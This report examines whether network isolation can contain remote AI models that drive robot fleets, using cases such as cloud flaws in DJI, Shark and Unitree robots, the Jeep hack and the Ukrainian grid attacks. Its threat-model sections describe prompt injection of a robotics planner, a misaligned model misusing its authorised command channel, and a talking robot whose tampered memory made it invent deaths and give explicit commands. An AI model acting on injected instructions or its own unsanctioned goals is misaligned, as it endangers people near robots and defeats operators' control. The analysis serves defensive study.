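# Whether network isolation can contain remote AI models that control robot fleets

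## How a remote model moves a robot, and what isolation can mean

Network isolation means limiting which computers can exchange data with which others. Factories, power stations and water works use it to keep intruders away from the equipment that does the physical work. Many robots take commands over a network from software that runs elsewhere, either in a data centre or on a server at the site. Increasingly, that software is a capable AI model, which this report calls a remote model. An operator may want to contain a remote model because someone could turn it against the site or because the model itself might misbehave. But the model has to reach the robot to be useful, so how much isolation can still do depends on where the commands travel.

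### From the model to the motor

Suppose a warehouse worker asks for a bin from a far shelf, and a four-legged robot with an arm is to fetch it. The model receives the request and live video, plans the steps and issues the first one, "go to shelf 12". Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's planning model for robots, issues that command as text. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs, text as the only output, and "function calling" among the model's tools. The model writes a function's name and input values, and other software runs the function.

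In a large operation, the order then goes to a fleet manager, the central software that assigns tasks to many robots. The fleet manager picks a robot and sends it the order over the site network, often by Wi-Fi. The robot's own computer works out a path and a series of target positions and speeds. Motor controllers turn those targets into electrical current, which drives the actuators. An actuator is any part that turns a signal into physical movement or force, such as a motor, a brake or a valve. The robot's command channel is the network path that carries orders to it from outside.

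*CLIFT* (2026) describes how a model's output becomes movement on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. The model supplies target joint angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking speed and a heading. A separate controller converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. The model issues 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only when the robot has finished it. *CLIFT* used a model built to run on the robot, but a remote model could send its output to the same controller.

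The control loop that keeps a robot balanced has to run on the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that this loop runs at 100 to 1,000 cycles a second in a four-legged robot, and that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make the robot miss a step on a staircase and fall. Almost all higher-level control can run elsewhere, and designers differ in how much of it they move off the robot.

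Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans a robot's actions and leaves the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows the model directing Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, through Spot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement. Developers reach the model through Google's API, over a connection that streams in both directions. For finer work, the model hands over to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *ABot-N0* (2026) describes a similar division, with the planner on a cloud server and navigation and obstacle avoidance on the robot, so that the robot can carry on when the network fails.

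Google's earlier *Gemini Robotics* (2025) moved more of the work off the robot, running most of the VLA in the cloud and only a small decoder on the robot's computer. The cloud part returned its output in under 160 milliseconds, and the total delay from camera image to movement was about 250 milliseconds. The robot still moved smoothly because each output contained a sequence of small actions, which the robot carried out at 50 per second. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) extends the same idea to slow links. Its cloud model plans from an out-of-date image, and a module near the robot corrects the plan using a fresh image.

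The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a setup with almost nothing between the remote model and the robot. For assembly work with several arms, a VLA on a cloud processor predicts the movements, software converts them into the arm maker's command language, and the commands go straight to the arm controllers ten times a second. The model takes 70 to 80 of the 100 milliseconds in each cycle, so the survey describes it as essential to avoid the 5 to 15 milliseconds that the usual robot middleware would add. Any containment software that inspected commands on their way to the arm would have to fit into the same limited time.

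Some operators run the model on the robot itself, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents a separate on-device model for robots that have to work without a connection. But operators usually have more reason to run the model on a remote server. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a powerful server responded up to about three times faster than a computer on the robot, even after the network delay. It also cites earlier work in which on-board computing cut battery life by up to about 45%, and notes that one server can serve several robots.

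The remote model does not have to be a robotics product either. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) gave OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra an interface to a robot's arms, torso, head and wheeled or walking base. The model used these to take out rubbish, open a door and go through it, and fetch a cup from a cabinet. The tests also included handling objects with a real robot.

Some fleet-management software also uses AI. Amazon coordinates the movement of its warehouse robots with a model called DeepFleet. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that the company had more than a million of these robots. Amazon said that they work in more than 300 facilities and put the gain in travel efficiency from DeepFleet at 10% (Field Technologies Online, 2025). A fault at this level can affect every robot that the model directs, while a fault in one robot's computer affects only that robot.

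### Layers and barriers

Plant engineers have had to consider such paths for much longer than operators of robot fleets have. An industrial control system is the set of computers and controllers that run physical equipment in plants, grids and factories. Engineers usually describe its network as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The levels below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. The right-hand column shows roughly where the parts of a robot fleet fit in these levels.

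| Level | What sits there in a plant | Approximate counterpart in a robot fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Order system, connection to an outside model provider |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, data archives | Fleet manager, on-site model server |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or cell, operator screens | Console for a group of robots |
| 1 | Local controllers | Robot computer, motor controllers |
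| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Cameras, motors, brakes |

The stack is meant to stop trouble in the office network before it reaches the machines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends putting a buffer network between office and plant so that no traffic passes directly between them, and keeping the most critical communications in the most secure layer. This advice has become more necessary as plant systems have changed. Early systems stood alone and used specialised equipment. Later ones use ordinary computers and network protocols and, according to NIST, are much less isolated as a result.

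Four kinds of protection come up again and again in this field:

- **Segmentation** divides a network into zones and allows only listed traffic between them. Firewalls usually enforce the list, so the protection is as good as the list and the firewall's software.
- A **one-way link**, or data diode, is hardware that can physically carry data in one direction only. No change of settings can reverse it.
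- An **air gap** is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. People can still carry laptops and memory sticks across it.
- A **safety controller** is a separate controller whose only task is to bring a machine to a safe state when a limit is passed. It does nothing to keep a bad order out, and acts only on the physical result.

A remote model that drives robots is an unusual arrangement for this stack. CISA expects large language models to sit at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data that the plant has exported. It recommends designs that push data out to the AI system "without granting persistent inbound access", and it advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. The robot products above put a language model at the top of the stack, or outside the building, and have it send orders down to level 1 all day. CISA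 was writing for critical infrastructure, and a warehouse that moves parcels can reasonably accept more risk than a waterworks. But CISA's concern still applies to the warehouse, because attackers could also use a standing connection that lets orders in.

### Why remote control excludes an air gap

A remote model can move a robot only if its commands reach the robot from outside. An air gap blocks all outside commands, so a remote model cannot control a robot that is air-gapped from it.

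Two common arrangements can hide this. In the first, a company runs the model on its own server and disconnects the whole site from the internet. This is a real air gap and it keeps outsiders out, but it doesn't separate the model from the robots, because both are inside it. When someone claims an air gap, it helps to ask what is on each side.

In the second arrangement, the site firewall refuses all incoming connections, and the robot or fleet manager opens the connection to the model. This blocks strangers who try to connect from outside. But once the connection is open, data flows both ways, so the model's commands still enter the site as replies.

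One-way links don't make isolation work either. If the link runs only towards the robot, the model can send commands but gets no sensor data back. Gemini Robotics ER 2 would be close to useless in this setup because it uses video to check whether a step has succeeded. A simpler planner might still be able to send a morning list of jobs to robots that navigate on their own. Even then, the link wouldn't protect the robots from anything the model sends.

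If the one-way link carries data only from the robot to the model, the model can observe the robot but not control it. This design works well for monitoring and is much like CISA's example of a maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. A person could read the model's advice and enter the commands by hand, which makes the person the command channel. This is fine for an occasional valve setting, but impractical for the robot tasks Parada describes, which last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Installing two one-way links, one in each direction, restores the model's control but also restores the two-way channel, though perhaps in a form that is easier to inspect.

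That leaves two uses for isolation: keeping the model from reaching machines it wasn't assigned, and limiting which commands it can send to those it controls.

The first job of isolation is ordinary network segmentation. A model that drives warehouse carts needs no network route to the loading-dock doors, the fire system or a neighboring firm's robots, and network operators can block those routes as they would for any other user.

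The second job is harder, and much depends on the interface. Developers who use Gemini Robotics ER 2 declare which functions the model may call, so a model limited to "go to" and "pick up" cannot send raw commands to a joint. The cloud-driven assembly arms accept far more, because the model's output is the movement itself. A short list of permitted orders is better than a long one, but permitted orders can still do harm. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second carries about 225 joules, enough to injure someone severely. "Go to shelf 12" is harmless when the aisle is empty but dangerous when someone is kneeling in it. The message is identical in both cases, so a firewall cannot tell them apart. Something close to the robot, with its own sensors and limits, has to make that distinction.

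The model can do some of this work. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed only once the area was clear. This helps prevent accidents but offers little protection if the model itself has gone wrong. In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

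### Three adversaries

Whether isolation helps depends on which adversary it is meant to stop. People tend to group three different adversaries together as "AI risk" to robots.

One kind of attacker is a person using an AI agent, a model that plans and acts over many steps using software tools. Unless this person is a disgruntled employee with a working login, they start without a command channel and have to get one. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots. This makes sense, because whoever holds those may never need to touch the robot's own network. Sabouri describes remote-operation services in which video and commands pass through the manufacturer's servers. The agent may make the attacker faster and more persistent, but they still face the same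 barriers as a person working alone.

Another is a model that an outsider has hijacked. CISA lists prompt injection among the risks. In this attack, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can take in web pages and search results as well as speech and camera images, and any of these can contain words the operator didn't write. The outsider doesn't need to break into the site, because the model already has access to the command channel and will use it on the outsider's behalf.

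The third is a model that pursues goals its operators don't want, with no outsider involved. It too has access to the command channel from the start, because its job is to send orders. An ordinary mistake can look much the same from the robot's end. If a model invents a location or sends a robot somewhere it shouldn't go, the order arrives in the same format and from the same address as every other order.

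Two of the three, the hijacked model and the misaligned model, therefore start with authorised access. Passwords, encryption and lists of approved senders check whether an order came from the authorised model, and in both these cases it did. These measures are still worth having because they are most of what stops the outside attacker, but they don't limit what an approved sender can order.

### Around the model and around the robot

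Isolation can also be applied at either end of the path between model and robot. Isolation around the model limits which websites, functions and robots the model can reach. Isolation around the robot limits who can reach it, ideally leaving one approved source of commands.

Isolating the robots helps much more than isolating the model against a person with an AI agent, because the attacker will bring their own model, which restrictions on the operator's model won't affect. Isolating the model helps more against hijacking. If a planner cannot open web pages, outsiders have fewer places to leave instructions for it, though they can still put them in view of the robots' cameras. Both kinds of isolation matter when a model pursues its own ends. Isolating the model is meant to limit it to its assigned robots. If that fails, the model is in roughly the same position as an outside attacker, and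 the safety of every other machine depends on whether it accepts commands from unauthorized senders.

The two ends often belong to different companies. A warehouse that rents a planner through an API can restrict its own network as strictly as it likes and choose which functions to offer the model, but it cannot inspect the data centre where the model runs. CISA advises operators to ask vendors where their models run, and whether the product can work on site or without a constant connection. Moving the model to a server on site gives the operator control of both ends, but also makes it responsible for securing them.

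Operators can also cut the link between the robots and the remote model. The last of the eight principles in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* is to have an isolation plan, and a robot fleet surely needs one. Cutting the link stops new orders but does not necessarily stop the robot. A humanoid built like the one in *CLIFT* could keep moving for up to 1.6 seconds, and the robot in *ABot-N0* is designed so that it can keep navigating. A four-legged robot has to keep balancing or it falls on whatever is beside it. An isolation plan therefore has to specify what each robot does once disconnected, and that behaviour has to be on the robot before anyone cuts the connection.

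## Vehicles and robots taken over through their makers' networks

In the summer of 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee over a mobile phone network. Since 2010, other researchers had shown that anyone who could send messages on a car's internal network could affect its physical systems. The usual objection to that work, according to Valasek and Miller's *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), was that an attacker would need close physical access to the car. Their attack on the Jeep showed that such access was unnecessary. The Jeep was an unaltered 2014 model from a dealer, and the study took several months, according to IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a US government notice to motorists.

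### Two boundaries in one car

The researchers got in through Uconnect, the car's Harman-Kardon entertainment unit, which had its own mobile connection through the US carrier Sprint. Kaspersky points out that every unit was on Sprint's network even if the owner had never bought a wireless service, so many owners probably didn't know their car was online. The unit offered a service on that network that accepted requests without checking whether the caller was authorised to make them. US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, the official US advisory, classes this as missing authorisation.

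CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, noted at the time that an attacker needed access to Sprint's network. Sprint sold that access to the public, though the designers may have thought of the network as a boundary. Miller and Valasek connected through their smartphones, according to Dark Reading's *Jeep Hack 0Day*.

A separate chip handled traffic between the entertainment unit and the parts that move the car. It should have acted as another boundary, but it accepted replacement software without checking who had written it. Once past that chip, the researchers could control steering and braking, lock the doors and shut off the engine. They could also disengage the transmission so that the accelerator pedal did nothing. CERT/CC says that Fiat Chrysler's vehicles had safety systems that reduced the effect of such an attack without fully preventing it. Internal partitions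 can be more effective than the Jeep's, as a later section on a helicopter shows.

One of the two fixes that followed was a software patch from Fiat Chrysler, which the researchers tested before they presented their work that August. On 24 July the company announced a recall, which covered 1.4 million vehicles according to ePanorama. The affected models also included Ram pickups, Dodge sports cars and Chrysler saloons with the same kind of unit. The patch dealt with the flaw inside the vehicle, so it helped whichever network a connection came from, but each vehicle stayed vulnerable until someone updated it.

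Sprint, meanwhile, blocked access to the vulnerable service across its network. This protected every car at once, including those whose owners ignored the recall notice, and eWeek's reporter thought it was perhaps even more important than the patch. But the faulty software remained in the cars, and the protection lasted only as long as Sprint kept the block in place. The block also covered only traffic that Sprint carried, so it could not prevent access through the car's Wi-Fi, a route Miller and Valasek had also found for cars whose owners paid for that service.

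Sprint's block is good evidence for network isolation, but it is slightly misleading as a guide to robot fleets. Sprint could close that path because drivers could do without it, but an operator can't close a robot's command channel in the same way and has to control what passes along it instead. Carriers also sell closed private mobile networks for industrial equipment, and the next section describes how one of them performed.

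### One owner's credential, thousands of robots

In several of the robot cases of 2025 and 2026, the weak point was on the maker's servers. Many home robots keep a connection open to the maker's cloud service, which relays commands from the owner's phone app. The service has to establish who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may command this particular robot (authorisation). Makers tend to get the login working early because nothing functions without it. A missing authorisation check is easier to overlook because the app still works normally for honest customers.

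Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected his own program using a genuine token, taken from his vacuum, that proved he owned it. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to the server that relays messages between the robots and DJI's cloud. That server checked that a client was a real customer but did not limit which robots the customer could receive messages from.

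DJI repaired the fault on its servers. The company says it identified the problem in late January 2026 and patched it in early February, according to Particle News' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. TechRadar's early report, *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*, described the flaw as not fully fixed, with DJI still working on patches. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later judged that the flaw had been contained.

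SharkNinja, which makes Shark vacuums, had identified its machines more carefully. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate, a file that identifies it to Amazon's cloud. Copying one certificate should have given a thief control of only one vacuum, but the company had attached far too many permissions to the certificates. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a researcher who goes by tokay0 found that someone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reports that the commands ran as root, with full administrator rights on the receiving machine. The researcher reported the flaw in March 2026. James found it still unpatched on 17 July, and the researcher recorded a fix on 20 July. SharkNinja made the change in its cloud,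 so owners had nothing to install.

In October, Azdoufal also investigated Eiliko, a small talking robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises the investigation, which he carried out with The Verge. Weaknesses in the online service gave him access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet, to more than 31,000 profiles of children, and to functions that change how a robot behaves. The company would not answer questions about the exposure, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses have been fixed.

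Azdoufal used those functions to alter the stored memory of a reporter's Eiliko and change how its language model responded. The robot then got the reporter's name wrong, invented a fatal crash involving both parents and argued that the Earth is flat. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, however, it issued sexually explicit commands. Much like the hijacked model described in the previous section, it was working as built from material an outsider had written. Eiliko can do harm only by talking, but a remote model that relied on an equally exposed memory to direct a robot with arms could do more harm.

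Fleets in public places have had similar trouble, though the evidence is thinner. In August 2025 a researcher who publishes as BobDaHacker reported that anyone could control Pudu Robotics' service robots, which work in restaurants and hospitals. The researcher wrote to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams, then to more than 50 members of staff, and got no reply. Pudu answered within 48 hours after the researcher contacted its customers, including Skylark Holdings, which runs over 7,000 restaurants in Japan. This is the researcher's own account, but Pudu's answer thanked the researcher for reporting the vulnerability, which suggests that the flaw was real.

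The security firm IOActive (2026) describes a fleet of robot lawnmowers protected by a single set of credentials. It also argues that attacking robots now takes much less expertise because of AI. Azdoufal's vacuum is a fair example, since he had only set out to build a toy.

### Robots that a stranger nearby can reach

Some robots also accept commands from people nearby. The Unitree G1, the humanoid that *CLIFT* used, receives its Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth during initial setup. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics reported that anyone within Bluetooth range could exploit this process to take control of the robot. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* explains that every G1 used the same built-in encryption key, as did other Unitree models, so a key extracted from one robot would work on the others.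 The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the H1 humanoid as affected along with the G1, because they share firmware.

A year later Olivier Laflamme got the same result a different way on the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. The robot still accepted the first setup message from any nearby device without Bluetooth pairing. Further steps required that robot's own key. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree's cloud service supplied the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether the account holder owned the robot. Laflamme then used a software flaw on the robot to take full control of the computer that handles its walking. He also found a separate route to the same computer over the local network.

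Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. That closed the easy way to get a key, but it could not revoke keys already collected. Modern Robotics reports that new firmware followed on 1 September and is said to block the whole route, although Laflamme has not checked it. Unlike the ownership check, which Unitree added in the cloud, the firmware has to be installed on each robot.

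Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that runs its own Wi-Fi network. In July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. One let anyone connected to the robot's Wi-Fi open its administration page without logging in, according to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). From there they could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and operate its emergency stop. Another let a second person join a session without the operator noticing. The third let someone on the local network disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control. INCIBE's notice reported no fix, and Modern Robotics found the same wording in December.

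The emergency stop is the troubling item on that list because an operator who sees the robot misbehave would presumably try to stop it through the control app, and an attacker using these flaws could already have locked the operator out. An emergency stop sent over the same network as ordinary commands is subject to the same weaknesses.

Other robots are open to attack from the site's own network, where segmentation can help a good deal. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, records that some versions of Unitree's Go2 robot dog accepted certain control messages from any device on the local network, with no login. An older entry, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020), records that mobile transport robots from the Danish firm MiR had a control dashboard with default credentials printed in the company's manuals. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential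 to security of your robot* describes a 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms that let an attacker run commands without logging in. It warns that on a poorly segmented network, a compromised office workstation could be used to take over nearby arms. If the site allows only one named controller to reach the arm, the workstation can't send it anything. The flaw remains, but an attacker can exploit it from far fewer computers.

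### Demonstrated control and inferred exposure

Researchers found every flaw described above, and most of them tested only on their own machines or on those of people who had agreed. The large numbers in the headlines therefore include machines that could have been taken over as well as those that were.

| Case | What researchers did on real machines | What follows by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee | Controlled the steering, brakes and engine of one unaltered model | The same weakness in 1.4 million recalled vehicles |
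| DJI Romo | Received data from about 7,000 vacuums and watched a journalist's vacuum at work | Hostile control of the whole group |
| Shark | Took over a second vacuum that the researcher had bought | Control of other vacuums in the same cloud region |
| Energize Lab | Read stored conversations and altered one reporter's robot | Simultaneous changes to 68,000 robots |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Took over a robot and spread the attack to a second one in the same room | Spread through larger groups |

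The Romo case is closer to mass surveillance than to mass control of the robots' movements. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* describes access to camera pictures, sound, maps and status data, despite the word "control" in its title. Reading a robot's messages and sending it orders are separate permissions, and a server can restrict one but not the other.

The researcher watched one region of Shark's cloud for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those machines gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, so that is a reasonable estimate of how many vacuums in the region might have accepted an order. The researcher sent orders to only one. Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

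The inference is stronger in the Shark case, because the same cloud permissions covered the other vacuums, and it would be surprising if a third machine had behaved differently from the second. A spreading attack is harder to predict from a test in one room, because robots in the field run different firmware versions, are sometimes switched off and are often out of one another's range. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) raised the possibility of robot-to-robot spread a year before Laflamme tried it, and his test makes it credible only on a small scale.

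### What a database of robot flaws can tell an operator

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis used data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics reports that attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed weaknesses, or 79%, over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. Most of the rest presumably need an account or a program already on the machine, the usual category between those two.

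The database contains 255 records specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them (about 65%) over a network without a login or a mistake by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (just under half), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical safety effects, but stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks.

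These figures, like the individual cases, suggest that missing logins are common in robots and that repairs are slow or at least poorly documented. But the records cover only what somebody chose to examine and then disclosed, so a maker whose products attract researchers will have many entries, while one whose products nobody has tested will have none. Each flaw counts once, whether it affects a dozen laboratory machines or half a million vacuums. "No confirmed fix" also includes flaws that a maker repaired without telling anyone.

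The counts are also a poor guide to how often attackers strike. VulnCheck, a company that tracks the use of software flaws, found confirmed exploitation of about 1% of the vulnerabilities from 2025. That figure covers software in general and does not apply directly to robots, where fewer people are watching for attacks, but it shows that vulnerabilities can far outnumber those known to have been exploited. The security firm VicOne, which helped to build the database, also has a commercial interest, as it describes itself as a provider of security for "Physical AI" (VicOne, 2026). CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory as organisers of the community's robot-hacking village. These ties are no reason to doubt the arithmetic, though they might influence the choice of which figures to put first.

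The headline figure of 79% is hard to apply to network isolation because it combines attacks over a network with attacks from nearby. A firewall may stop an attack that has to cross the site network, but it can't stop one that arrives by Bluetooth. The "over a network" category also doesn't separate out attacks through the maker's own service, whose traffic the firewall already allows.

### Why a perimeter would have let the orders through

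Suppose a company had bought a few hundred of the affected Shark vacuums for its offices and put them behind a firewall that blocked all incoming connections and let the vacuums contact only the maker's cloud service. This careful segmentation would have kept out anyone scanning the internet for open machines, but not someone with a certificate from another Shark vacuum. That person could have sent a command to the cloud service, which would have accepted it and passed it to a vacuum over the connection the vacuum had opened. The firewall could not have distinguished that command from one sent by the company's facilities manager.

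The same reasoning applies to Romo and Energize Lab, and to Pudu if the researcher's account is right. In each case, the attacker could use the service that managed the robots. The operator's only sure defence at the network level was to disconnect the robots from that service, which would also have disabled the functions that depended on it. Otherwise, the maker's server or the robot had to reject the attacker's requests.

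Segmentation would still have been useful in that office, because the firewall limits where an intruder can go from the robot even when it can't block the intruder's commands to the robot. Access to a Shark vacuum could expose its stored Wi-Fi password, which is of little use to a thief if the network contains only vacuums. Modern Robotics also advises households to keep smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network.

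A shared service also makes a single mistake affect more robots. If every site ran its own separately configured fleet manager, an attacker would have to get into one site after another, and a configuration error at one site would affect only the robots there. DJI's server applied the same rules to every Romo, so one missing limit exposed machines in 24 countries. A repair can reach every robot in the same way. DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree each closed a hole for all their customers by changing a server, much as Sprint did for the Jeep, though the Jeep's own software needed a recall. Centralised control therefore tends to produce flaws that affect many machines but end quickly once the maker acts, which took SharkNinja about four months.

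A remote model is another user of a service like this. Segmentation can keep the model away from machines it wasn't assigned if they are at different network addresses. It fails when all the robots sit behind one fleet service, because the model needs a route to that service to control even one of them, and orders for robot 12 and robot 300 look the same at the network level. Only the authorisation check inside the service then separates the robots. A model with a credential like Shark's could reach any robot in the fleet without breaking into anything, whether because an outsider had hijacked it or because it had used the wrong robot number. Giving each model a credential that works only for its own robots takes comparatively little work, provided that the service enforces the limit.

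A firewall controls only the traffic that passes through it, so it can't block short-range radio, such as a Bluetooth message sent directly from a nearby device to a robot. IOActive describes a window-cleaning robot that could be reached by radio from 70 metres away, which in a city may well mean from the street or another building. A mobile robot might also move within an attacker's range during the day, for example from deep inside a warehouse to beside the public entrance.

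Keeping such a robot off the internet may not help either. In his attack on the G1, Laflamme requested the key through his own account, and the cloud service would have returned it whether or not the robot was online. Until July 2026, a stranger in Bluetooth range with a Unitree account could have obtained the key to a laboratory's G1 even if the laboratory had disconnected the robot from every network in the building.

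## Power grids in Ukraine and Poland

Researchers carried out the robot and car takeovers described so far, but real attackers have attacked power grids. Grid companies have long run machinery from a distance. A dispatcher can click on a diagram of the network to open a circuit breaker, the switch that connects or cuts off a power line, at a substation many kilometres away. Much like a robot fleet, a grid has central software that controls actuators over a network.

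### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Power was back within about six hours. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on a US team's interviews with staff, reports that the attacks came within 30 minutes of one another and that several people outside the companies opened the breakers remotely. The team could not examine the technical evidence for itself, but the separate accounts it collected supported one another.

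*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre) and SANS (a security training organisation), traces the break-in to emails with malicious attachments. These gave the intruders access to the office networks more than six months before the blackout. The control networks were separate, but staff could enter them from the office through a VPN, an encrypted connection for remote users. The intruders stole staff logins from the office network and used them on the VPN, which apparently required only a password.

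Once across, the intruders opened the breakers with the operators' own control software. E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 substations offline and thought the true number was higher. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate, put it at more than 50 in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*. Malware found on the companies' computers helped the intruders get in and slowed the repairs. None of it could have opened a breaker, although early press reports blamed it for the outage.

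An intruder's order to open a breaker reached the substation from approved software, under a real employee's login and in the usual format. The companies had firewalls, antivirus software and access controls, but none of these could distinguish the intruder's order from a dispatcher's. Lee and Conway note that the system was designed to let the control room open breakers, so there was no flaw to patch. According to E-ISAC and SANS, allowing only approved programs to run would not have helped much, because the intruders were using approved programs. A robot operator whose remote model was hijacked would have the same problem.

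E-ISAC and SANS suggest limiting what each sender can do. If one workstation can operate only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder at either can black out only half the area. The software could also require a dispatcher to confirm each switching order. Confirmation is practical for a breaker that rarely moves, but much less so for a robot that receives orders all day.

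The intruders locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried orders to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers again from the control room. Recovery depended on staff who still knew how to run the grid by hand. According to Lee and Conway, the companies then went without automation for almost a year. Few robot fleets have a manual mode, though stopping their work usually does much less harm than a blackout does to a city.

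CISA told operators to plan for safe operation or shutdown as if the control system were actively working against them, a lesson that applies to both grids. It also advised them to control remote access themselves and limit how long it lasts. A remote model that directs robots all day can't easily work within a time limit, because its connection has to stay open as long as the robots work.

The second blackout came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, when the national transmission company lost control of a substation outside Kyiv. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* concludes that the intruders had probably entered the company's office network early that year. They crossed to the control network through a computer that the company had connected to both. Parts of Kyiv and the surrounding region lost power for over an hour. OT Security Notes (2026) puts the loss at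 about 200 megawatts, or a fifth of the city's consumption. SecurityWeek reports that Joe Slowik, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the attackers intended much greater damage.

This time malware sent the orders, again using the control system's legitimate functions. Lee and Conway estimate that the malware did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. A dispatcher who sees breakers opening one after another for 45 minutes has some chance of cutting the connection, but 45 seconds is hardly enough time to work out what is happening. A remote model can also issue orders at that speed.

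### Thirty wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in snow and hard frost, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, attributes all the attacks to a single actor and compares them to arson because their only aim was destruction.

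A wind or solar farm connects to the grid at a substation that is usually unstaffed. The distribution operator, which runs the regional grid, monitors and controls the substation remotely. At every affected site, one device served as both the firewall and the VPN gateway. Its login was exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Some of these devices had also had serious software flaws for long periods. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen login could have given access to several. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs because the intruder had reset every device.

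Many of the farms had divided their networks into zones, but the firewall that separated the zones also faced the internet, and the intruder had administrator rights on it. Those rights probably gave the intruder a login valid in every zone. If no such login existed, the intruder could have changed the firewall's rules to create one. The zones would have helped against trouble that started inside one of them, but they offered no protection once the intruder controlled the firewall.

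Behind the firewall, much of the equipment still had its factory passwords. The intruder corrupted the software of some controllers so that they restarted endlessly, and deleted the files of others. Some controller models could check that new software was genuine before installing it, but no site had turned this check on, and CERT Polska notes that a known flaw would have let the intruder bypass it. Where the administrator password on the computer that displayed the substation's status had been changed to a unique one, the intruder failed to guess it, and the computer survived.

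The farms kept generating power throughout because their turbines and panels did not need new instructions from outside. The ruined controllers had connected each substation to the distribution operator, so the operator could no longer monitor or control the site. A robot whose remote model plans every step needs constant instructions, so it stops working when it loses the connection.

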